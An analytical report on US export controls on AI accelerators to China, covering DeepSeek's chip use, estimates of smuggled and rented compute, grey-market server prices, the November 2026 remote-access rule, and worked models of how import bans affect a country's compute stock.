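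step time = calculation time + communication that does not overlap with calculation

If each training step involves four seconds of calculation and one of waiting, the cluster wastes a fifth of its time. Adding chips shortens the calculation but not necessarily the waiting, so a larger cluster needs a faster interconnect to benefit. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus among distant sites could therefore reduce its value for large training runs more than for inference.

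The H800, with its slowed links, was an early test of how much a weak interconnect matters. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, using nearly 2.8 million chip-hours, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. That works out at 57 days. The slower links did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model, but they took up engineers' time and some of the processors' capacity. In its technical report, DeepSeek asked chipmakers for separate communication hardware to free more of each processor for training, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*.

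Software makes chips from different companies harder to swap. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a program tuned for it will not run directly on Huawei's Ascend chips. When researchers invent a new operator (one of the basic calculations inside a model), moving it to Chinese chips normally takes weeks to months, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언*. DeepSeek now uses TileLang, a language from Peking University that lets programmers write an operator once and compile it for several kinds of chip. According to OhmyNews, TileLang cuts the delay almost to zero. The loss of performance is 1 to 2%, according to minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting cited in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

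Those claims come from people who stand to gain from the switch, and a program that runs on the first day may run badly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked how fast various chips ran DeepSeek's V4 model after its release and reported a hundredfold improvement within 26 days. A gain that large usually means the first version was very poor, so tuning can add nearly a month before a cluster is much use for a new model.

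### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, DeepSeek tried to develop its next flagship model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025, but switched to Nvidia chips for some of the training because the results were not good enough. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

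Huawei's chips have done better at other work. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on them for inference in April 2026, and large Chinese internet companies rushed to order the new Ascend 950, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. In June a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 of the older 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes far less computing than the original training, so the claim, which comes from the Shenzhen government, does not contradict the reports of failure in 2025.

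By 2026 quantity had become a problem too. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting that May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Huawei had allotted the company 16,000 Ascend 950s. He estimated that training a model with 800 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each piece of text, would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei's allotment was 8% of the Ascend estimate. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic.

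Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip needs care because he did not say which task he had in mind or how he made the comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Ascend 950 is about half as powerful as an H100, which makes 16,000 of them equivalent to 8,000 H100s. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reports a calculation from mainland media that treats the 950 as equal to one H100 and a B200 as equal to two, which makes the same 16,000 chips equivalent to 16,000 H100s. At the media's rate for the B200, Liang's figure of 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips comes to 8,000 H100s, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

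All three compare chips, but a data centre has to house whole systems. Huawei's full Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins 8,192 processors across 160 cabinets, so 200,000 processors would fill about 3,900 cabinets, compared with 695 racks for 50,000 GB300s. Huawei has not published a comparable power figure. Still, a developer that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's needs more floor space and more links between chips, and each additional link could fail during a training run.

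Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. That would be about a year and a half after Washington stopped sales of the H20. Even if the chips arrive on time, DeepSeek will have to show that it can complete a large training run on them.

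### Ten thousand H200s for ninety days

The amount of training a cluster can do is:

training operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into the model, after waiting, faults and overheads. An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) give:

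10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so 40% is reasonable for a skilled team. DeepSeek's utilisation for V3 was lower. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, a short piece of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of what its H800s could have done at their 16-bit peak. That fraction slightly overstates utilisation, because V3 did much of its arithmetic in faster 8-bit form.

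Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A company with 10,000 H200s could match that in about 111 days if it used them for nothing else. Frontier developers in 2026 probably use much more.

If the 90 days start at delivery and installation takes 3 to 12 weeks, the chips run for only 6 to 69 of those days, and the total falls to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Running time also matters for the mainland media's estimate, reported by The Standard, that DeepSeek needs 30,000 H100s for its next model. The estimate is hard to assess because it doesn't include a training time, and half as many chips could do the same job in about twice as long.

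The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, 60 times as many as 10,000 could. They would be unlikely to reach that utilisation on a single model, but sixty separate clusters could. Every 30 days in storage loses as much computing as twenty 90-day runs on 10,000 chips. Some of that computing may only be postponed, since a chip that starts work six months late may also retire later, but by then developers elsewhere will be using newer hardware.

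## Resale, smuggling and rented compute

Chinese developers can also get computing power from existing accelerators without a new license. They can buy used, surplus or smuggled chips, or rent remote access to machines in another country. None of this requires new wafers, so it can grow within weeks or months of a rule change. A ban therefore reduces their access to computing power by less than the fall in official sales suggests.

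Resale is the sale of an accelerator by someone who bought it, such as a cloud company replacing its old servers. Smuggling means taking controlled chips into a country without the licence that US rules require. The two overlap because a smuggled chip can be resold several times after it arrives.

| Source | Time until a developer can use it | Effect on compute inside the country | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
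| Resale within the country | 1 to 4 months | None, unless the seller had left the chips idle | Few owners want to sell |
| Smuggling | 2 to 6 months | Adds chips | Prosecution, high prices, no support from the maker |
| Remote access | Days to weeks, on free machines | None, but adds usable compute | Free capacity abroad, rules on the provider |

These times are rough assumptions. For bought chips, they include the 3 to 12 weeks that installation takes at a ready site.

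### Used and surplus chips

A used H100 needs the same export licence for China as a new one. US rules also cover transfers inside a country, so even a sale between two Chinese companies can need permission. The chips Chinese companies bought lawfully are mostly older or weaker models: A100s from before the 2022 rule, then the A800, H800 and H20.

On 16 September 2026, sellers in China were asking 5.39 million yuan (about $800,000) for decommissioned eight-chip H200 servers, according to *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026), a report from the commodity-price tracker Shanghai Metals Market. These servers had probably entered the country without a licence. The US was already restricting such chips when the H200 went on sale in 2024, licensed sales to China began only in the summer of 2026, and few companies would scrap a server they had received a month earlier.

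The used servers cost only about 6% less than new ones. Buyers normally want a much bigger discount for hardware that has lost part of its working life, so these buyers were probably paying mainly for immediate delivery. Most sellers wanted to sell at least 32 servers at a time, but about 60% of buyers' enquiries were for fewer than ten.

The four lots that Shanghai Metals Market listed total 422 servers, or 3,376 chips, which is about 4% of the 89,000 H200s implied by Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter to October. The count may be too high because several brokers can advertise the same lot. It also covers only one firm's contacts over a few days, and there does not seem to be a good count of the whole market.

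### Estimates of smuggled compute

Discussions of chip smuggling usually start with a 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year and 6% of the inference compute. For training, the full range was 1% to 40%.

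CNAS did not get these numbers by adding up confirmed shipments. It extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model, and the width of the range reflects how little anyone knows about the cases that stay hidden. In its simplest form, the problem is:

smuggled chips = known smuggled chips ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

Investigators' count of the smuggled chips they find can be fairly good, but the share of the trade they catch is close to a guess. Finding 30,000 chips implies a true total of 60,000 if they catch half the trade and 300,000 if they catch a tenth.

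In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a larger estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. The median comes to about 10.4 billion TPP, slightly more than the total for the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

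The two medians are hard to compare because CNAS counted chips over one year and Epoch AI counted computing power over several years. A smuggler who switches from H100s to B200s more than doubles the computing power smuggled without moving any more chips. Epoch AI's higher median is therefore weak evidence that CNAS underestimated smuggling in 2024.

Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, about the same as the low end of Epoch AI's range. The low end is right only if almost all of the trade was discovered. The median implies that about 45% was discovered, which would be high for most contraband, although AI servers are harder to hide because they are bulky and expensive and the buyer has to house them somewhere. Some of the missing chips may also be outside China.

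Epoch AI also says that the known cases equal about a quarter of the compute China acquired legally or made itself, which implies that legal and domestic compute totals roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about 19% of China's total compute at the low end of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. This range is wide enough to support arguments both that export controls have failed and that they have worked.

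Individual court cases involve far fewer chips. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, the US Justice Department described a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $27,000 each, that is about 5,900 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and Taiwan indicted nine people that year over shipments of Supermicro servers to the mainland. Indictments are accusations, and even a conviction would prove only the shipments in that case.

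Trade statistics can point to smuggling that no one has caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 85,000 accelerators. But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling. The importer may record where the goods originally came from, while the exporter records only their next stop. Many servers also contain no AI accelerators. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, as Epoch AI says, but does not prove it.

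Smuggled supply seems to respond to new products within months. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300, a Blackwell chip that the US bars from China, in September 2025, and sellers in China were quoting a price for B300 servers before the end of the year. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted servers and that diversion is "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but its point about size is reasonable because parts fail often in large training clusters.

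### What black-market prices show

In late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). One unnamed source quoted by CNA said this was about three times the price a year earlier. That is consistent with Shanghai Metals Market's figure of 2.1 to 2.2 million yuan for the low point in late 2025.

The price of a B300 server rose even more, nearly doubling from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, cites a Financial Times report of more than 8 million yuan. By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, or about 23 million yuan, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale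 in China*.

| Period | H200 server, million yuan | B300 server, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.1 to 2.2 | About 4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 4.8 to 5 | About 7 in April |
| Mid-September 2026 | 5.75 to 5.78 | Not reported |
| End of October 2026 | More than 6 | More than 20 (Blackwell servers in general) |
| Late November 2026 | Not reported | Up to about 23 |

Prices in China can also rise because memory becomes more expensive or worldwide demand grows, so the best measure of scarcity there is the premium over the American price. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about $500,000 in the United States and the equivalent of $570,000 in China, a premium of only 14%. Smugglers were apparently bringing in enough servers to keep the two prices close. By April the Chinese price was 1.8 times the American one, and by late November it was five to six times the American one.

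Reuters' sources linked the jump in April to the prosecution of Liaw the month before, which suggests that enforcement can reduce supply within weeks. But demand was rising too. Morgan Stanley said that Chinese models had increased their share of worldwide token usage from 5% to 32% in a year. That growth could raise the premium even if smugglers were bringing in as many chips as before, or more, so the premium alone is not enough to tell how many chips are arriving.

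An offer price is even weaker evidence, because it records what a seller hopes to get, and the seller may have no server. Shanghai Metals Market warned that the risk of false quotes was rising, and found some sellers of Blackwell-type cards demanding full payment in advance. Quotes can also cover different machines, quantities or tax arrangements. Many quotes rising together, as they did in September, are better evidence than a single very high quote.

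Records of completed purchases are rare. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university tender result of 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. At that price, eight cards would cost about 3.5 million yuan, 42% less than the quoted price of a complete server. Some of the difference is because a server also includes processors, memory and fast links between its chips. The rest could be because buyers pay less than the asking price, but one purchase of two cards is too little evidence to tell.

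The premium also gives a rough value for official permission. Nvidia's licensed H200s reportedly cost $27,000 each, while the quoted server price comes to $112,000 per chip. Even if the rest of the server costs $100,000, sellers were asking buyers without permission for about $70,000 more per chip. A large import approval from Beijing would reduce that premium, so anyone holding a stock of grey-market H200s risks a loss.

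Some companies that could not afford a B300 server in April looked into renting one instead. The Standard reports rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month, apparently per server, on a one-year contract. At that rate, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan for a server and rented it out would take 37 months to recover the price.

### Renting abroad

Renting is the fastest way to replace chips that a company cannot buy. If a data centre in Malaysia has an idle cluster, a Chinese customer can start moving data and software to it as soon as the two sides sign a contract. If the cluster still has to be built, the customer waits as long as it would for any other new cluster.

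A gap in US export rules helped the business of renting computing power to Chinese customers grow. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But it did not expressly say that this included renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

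There is no good count of how much compute Chinese companies rent. BIS did not publish a figure with its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The total supply available to rent is easier to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million are available to rent commercially. The 9 million excludes chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that do not offer cloud services, and chips set aside for America's leading AI developers.

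The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Based on the TPP figures for those products, the two deals come to about 5,000 and 82,000 H100-equivalents. If both clusters are built, together they would take up about 1% of the rentable total.

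If Chinese customers rent between 1% and 10% of all rentable compute, that would be 90,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. The deals partly support the bottom of that range, but the top is only an assumption. A few hundred thousand seems a reasonable guess, with much of it in South-East Asia. That would be less than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute but more than Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China, which were at most about 122,000 chips by late October.

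Nvidia was evidently worried about how much its partners depended on Chinese customers. According to Sen's *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, it reportedly asked data-centre partners around the world in early November to earn at least 51% of their cloud revenue from customers outside China. The request suggests that Chinese customers made up a substantial share of some partners' business.

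### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the remote-access rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

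With H100s or H200s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 chips, citing TechCrunch. That is equivalent to 95 eight-chip servers, about 333 B200s or fewer than five GB200 racks. INF Tech's reported cluster would be almost seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's more than a hundred times. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold without a licence, as a low-volume order.

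A Chinese company could still do useful work below the threshold. In about five months, 750 chips could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used to train V3. But much larger models, or a chatbot with tens of millions of users, would need far more chips. The chip total also covers "linked data centres", separate sites that pool their resources, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one cluster among several buildings.

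The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer inside the country, which needs a licence even if the chip does not move. A Thai operator that imported H100s for local companies would need permission before renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. According to WilmerHale, the rule covers anyone who has the hardware, including operators that did not import it, and there is no exception for American companies' data centres.

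Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case. An ordinary application can take 90 days or more, so a provider that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they met certain conditions and arrived by 19 December.

The same rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government considers these countries more likely than most to let chips through to prohibited users. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Other law firms may have left it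 out because exports to the Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 rules. Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores those rules for several groups of countries.

Providers do not need a licence if they report the arrangement to BIS and their customers use the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks or suggests products, services or content. The definition excludes any system that generates new content. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos people see, but not to train a chatbot. Enforcing this limit could be difficult because the same accelerators can do both.

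### Why the loss can be immediate

Unlike a ban on sales, a limit on rentals can cut off access to chips already in use. A provider can close an account without waiting for manufacturing, shipping or customs.

Suppose Chinese companies rent 200,000 H100-equivalents abroad and would otherwise install 20,000 new ones a month at home. A ban on sales costs them 20,000 after one month and takes ten months to reach 200,000. If foreign providers close all the accounts, the loss is 200,000 on the first day. Adding up the lost computing time over *t* months gives:

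loss from the sales ban = 20,000 × *t*² ÷ 2

loss from the rental ban = 200,000 × *t*

The rental ban removes more computing time than the sales ban for the first 20 months, after which the sales ban overtakes it. These round numbers are based on the assumptions that nobody finds a replacement and that BIS grants no licences. Resale and smuggling make the first assumption unlikely to hold.

The actual change will probably be less sudden, because existing providers have until February. New contracts are more exposed because the licence requirement is already in force. Some effects may have started before the rule took effect. In September, Shanghai Metals Market attributed the rise in H200 prices partly to reports that BIS was drafting such a rule. Companies that expected to lose rented capacity had good reason to buy their own chips.

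When an operator closes a Chinese customer's account, the chips are still available to rent to someone else, perhaps at a lower price, so a Malaysian or American developer may gain some of the compute the Chinese one loses. The customer also has to move its data and software before the account closes, and an interrupted training run is useful only if the company can continue it on other machines.

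### Doubts about the law and its enforcement

Congress gave BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology, but it is unclear whether this covers a service that provides remote access to goods without moving them. BIS earlier advised that it does not. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to control such access but has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale reads that support as an apparent admission that BIS needed a new statute.

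The government's best answer is that it is regulating the chips. The licence covers the supply or transfer of hardware for a particular use, and BIS has long controlled goods according to their use. This argument is fairly strong for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese customers, but weaker for a provider that continues an existing service, because nothing has been shipped and the use has not changed. WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that a licence for such a provider would lift. The penalty in the text is also indirect, since providers without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

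BIS also argues that some of this renting was always illegal. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as already covering chips whose main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, was a Chinese company. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review article mocks the idea that the ban had been there all along. Operators that relied on the earlier guidance now have to decide whether to report rentals they believed were legal.

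BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is probably still valid because BIS issued it, but BIS may put less effort into enforcing it if it did not want the rule. A court challenge would be difficult because the export-control statute exempts most BIS decisions from the usual grounds for suing an agency. A company would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether.

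Enforcement depends heavily on what foreign operators know and are willing to disclose. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask a data centre how it checks its customers, and that if the data centre will not answer, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, which is much harder for an operator to detect than a Chinese name on a contract.

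Washington's main leverage is its control over the next generation of chips. An operator that expects to buy Nvidia hardware for years has a strong reason to comply, even if it doubts that the rule is lawful. An operator that already has enough chips, or whose customers are mostly Chinese, has less to lose. BIS can also pressure governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export-control status among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

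By early December there was no public sign of a lawsuit, a licence granted under the rule or an amendment to it. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the original terms. Law firms differ by a day on when public comments close, probably because the sixtieth day, 18 January 2027, is a federal holiday. BIS could revise the rule after comments close, but it would have only about a month to do so before the February deadline for existing providers.

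## How fast a rule change alters a country's total compute

A country's installed compute is a stock, a quantity that exists on a given date. The accelerators it adds over a year are a flow. Rules on sales act on the flow:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + chips installed − chips retired

Suppose a country starts with 100 units of compute and would add 50 in a year, 30 of them imported. A complete import ban cuts the year's additions by 60%, from 50 units to 20, but it cuts total compute at the end of the year by only 20%, from 150 units to 120. These two percentages are easy to confuse. The November 2026 rule on rented compute can also directly reduce the compute a country already has.

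A rule on chip sales affects a country's total compute sooner when that total is growing fast. If the total grew 5% a year, an import ban would take decades to matter much, but AI compute grows far faster than that.

### How fast compute is growing

The world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, and new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024, according to Epoch AI. If owners retired few chips, about two-thirds of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 had been installed that year.

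Growth in compute has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions rose about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times. These estimates are consistent. If the stock grew from 1 to 3 during 2025, the world added 2 that year. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would be 5, raising the stock from 3 to 8, or 2.7 times. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Later estimates for roughly the same date are closer to 20 million.

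China's stock is much harder to count. ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
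| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Only the first three rows, which total about 1.8 million, count compute located in China. The figure for rented compute comes from a simulation that allows for undiscovered deals, and it is well above the total of the reported contracts.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing needed to train and serve China's models, and also reached 2.8 million. That agreement depends on an assumption about how much of their fleet Chinese companies use at any time. The second method gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes 20% use. At 30% the answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic,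 that is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million.

There seems to be no reliable published growth rate for China's compute, but the following estimates give a rough one. ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 is 312,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's 2025 shipments comes to about 550,000 at ChinaTalk's conversion rates, and the H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 add about 50,000. Other Chinese chipmakers had sold about 200,000 in total, perhaps half or more of them in 2025. On these figures, China added 1.0 to 1.1 million in 2025 and ended the year with 1.8 million, so its stock grew 2.3 to 2.6 times and doubled in nine or ten months. Legal imports made up only about 5% of the additions.

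CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) averaged two very different estimates to project that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026. Output would be lower than in 2025 because foreign memory was running out. If smugglers brought in as much as in 2025, China would add about 700,000 H200 equivalents, and its stock would take about 25 months to double. To keep doubling every ten months, China would have to add 2.3 million, of which licensed imports would have to supply about 1.6 million, or 70%.

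Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will hold 141,000 in early 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, equal to two-thirds of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

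### A worked case

Take a country whose installed compute is 100 today and would double every ten months if nothing changed. Licensed imports make up 60% of what it adds. Both numbers are round, but they are close to China's position in 2026 if its companies had tried to keep up their earlier growth by buying H200s. The planned stock after *t* months is:

S(*t*) = 100 × 2^(*t*/10)

A ban begins today, and buyers have enough chips in storage to continue as planned for six months. After that, they add only the 40% that does not come from licensed imports:

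loss at month *t* = 0.6 × (S(*t*) − S(6))

Permission works the same way in reverse. Suppose the country starts under a ban, with nothing in storage, and the government lifts the ban today. If the first licensed chips become usable after *d* months, then:

gain at month *t* = 0.6 × (S(*t*) − S(*d*))

| Month | Planned | New ban, six-month buffer | Ban stays in place | Ban lifted, 12-month delay | Ban lifted, 3-month delay |
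|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 152 | 152 | 121 | 121 | 138 |
| 12 | 230 | 183 | 152 | 152 | 216 |
| 24 | 528 | 302 | 271 | 450 | 514 |

The new ban has no effect for the first six months. The country has 20% less compute than planned at month 12 and 43% less at month 24. If the ban is lifted and new compute takes 12 months to become usable, which is about how long a seller needs to make everything from scratch and install it, the country gains nothing in the first year and 66% by the end of the second. If the seller has finished chips in stock and they are usable in three months, the gain is 42% after one year and 90% after two.

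The 43% loss and the 90% gain differ partly because they are percentages of different stocks. The loss is a share of the larger, planned stock and can never exceed 60%. The gain is a share of the smaller stock under the ban and approaches 150% in the long run. Comparing the two percentages directly makes allowing chips seem to have a larger effect than banning them, even though the same chips are involved.

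The ban's effect appears even more slowly when measured by computing done instead of machines in place at the end of the period. The country loses 7% of the chip-hours it would have had over the first 12 months, and 26% over the first 24. A model that takes six months to train and comes out a year after the ban would hardly be affected.

### What the result depends on

The case assumes that sites are ready when chips arrive, that no one retires old machines, that buyers do not ration their stock, and that the seller never catches up on deliveries missed during a delay. If the seller did catch up, the 12-month delay would no longer affect total compute by month 24, and the gain would be 95% instead of 66%. Because the country's needs are growing, a six-month buffer requires 31 stored units, which would last more than seven months at today's rate.

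The largest omission is that buyers find replacements for chips they can't import. The table changes one assumption at a time, and the fourth row assumes that smuggled, rented or domestic chips make up for half of any missing imports.

| Assumption | Ban: loss at month 12 | Ban: loss at month 24 | 12-month delay: gain at month 24 | 3-month delay: gain at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 43% | 66% | 90% |
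| Stock doubles every 7.5 months | 26% | 49% | 86% | 110% |
| Stock doubles every 15 months | 15% | 34% | 43% | 62% |
| Buyers replace half the missing imports | 10% | 21% | 22% | 30% |
| Imports are 15% of additions | 5% | 11% | 10% | 13% |

The two-year loss depends most on the import share and how easily imports can be replaced. A roughly twofold difference in growth rate, as between the second and third rows, moves the loss from 34% to 49%. Cutting the import share to 15% reduces the loss to 11%. The last row is close to what happened in 2026, when Nvidia's licensed H200 sales of at most 122,000 by late October were about 15% of the chips China seems to have been adding.

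Domestic production is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that to fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios puts the total computing power of Nvidia's output at about 210 times Huawei's in 2026 and 99 times in 2028. Rented compute is a more serious replacement. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published six months before BIS restricted such rentals, renting a modest share of the American cloud could already be adding more than 60% to the compute China owns.

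### Forecasts of what H200 and Blackwell sales would do

Most published forecasts compare the United States and China. The day before President Trump announced the H200 decision, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China would. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to somewhere between 6.7 and 1.2. (The body of the report says 1.3.)

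The ranges are wide partly because it is uncertain how widely developers will learn to use 4-bit arithmetic. A B300 does it three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and an H200 cannot do it, so wide use would increase the American lead. With 8-bit arithmetic, unlimited sales bring the ratio to between 4.0 and 1.3. The rest of the range comes from different guesses about how much China would buy. Khan and colleagues assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells, though a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

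That baseline came from an earlier forecast by the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where they work. The forecast concerned the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. Without exports, the United States would get 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Approving the B30A would cut that ratio to less than 4, and if every American chip company sold comparable products, China might get 1.1 times as much as the United States. The US government never approved the B30A, so the forecast remains untested.

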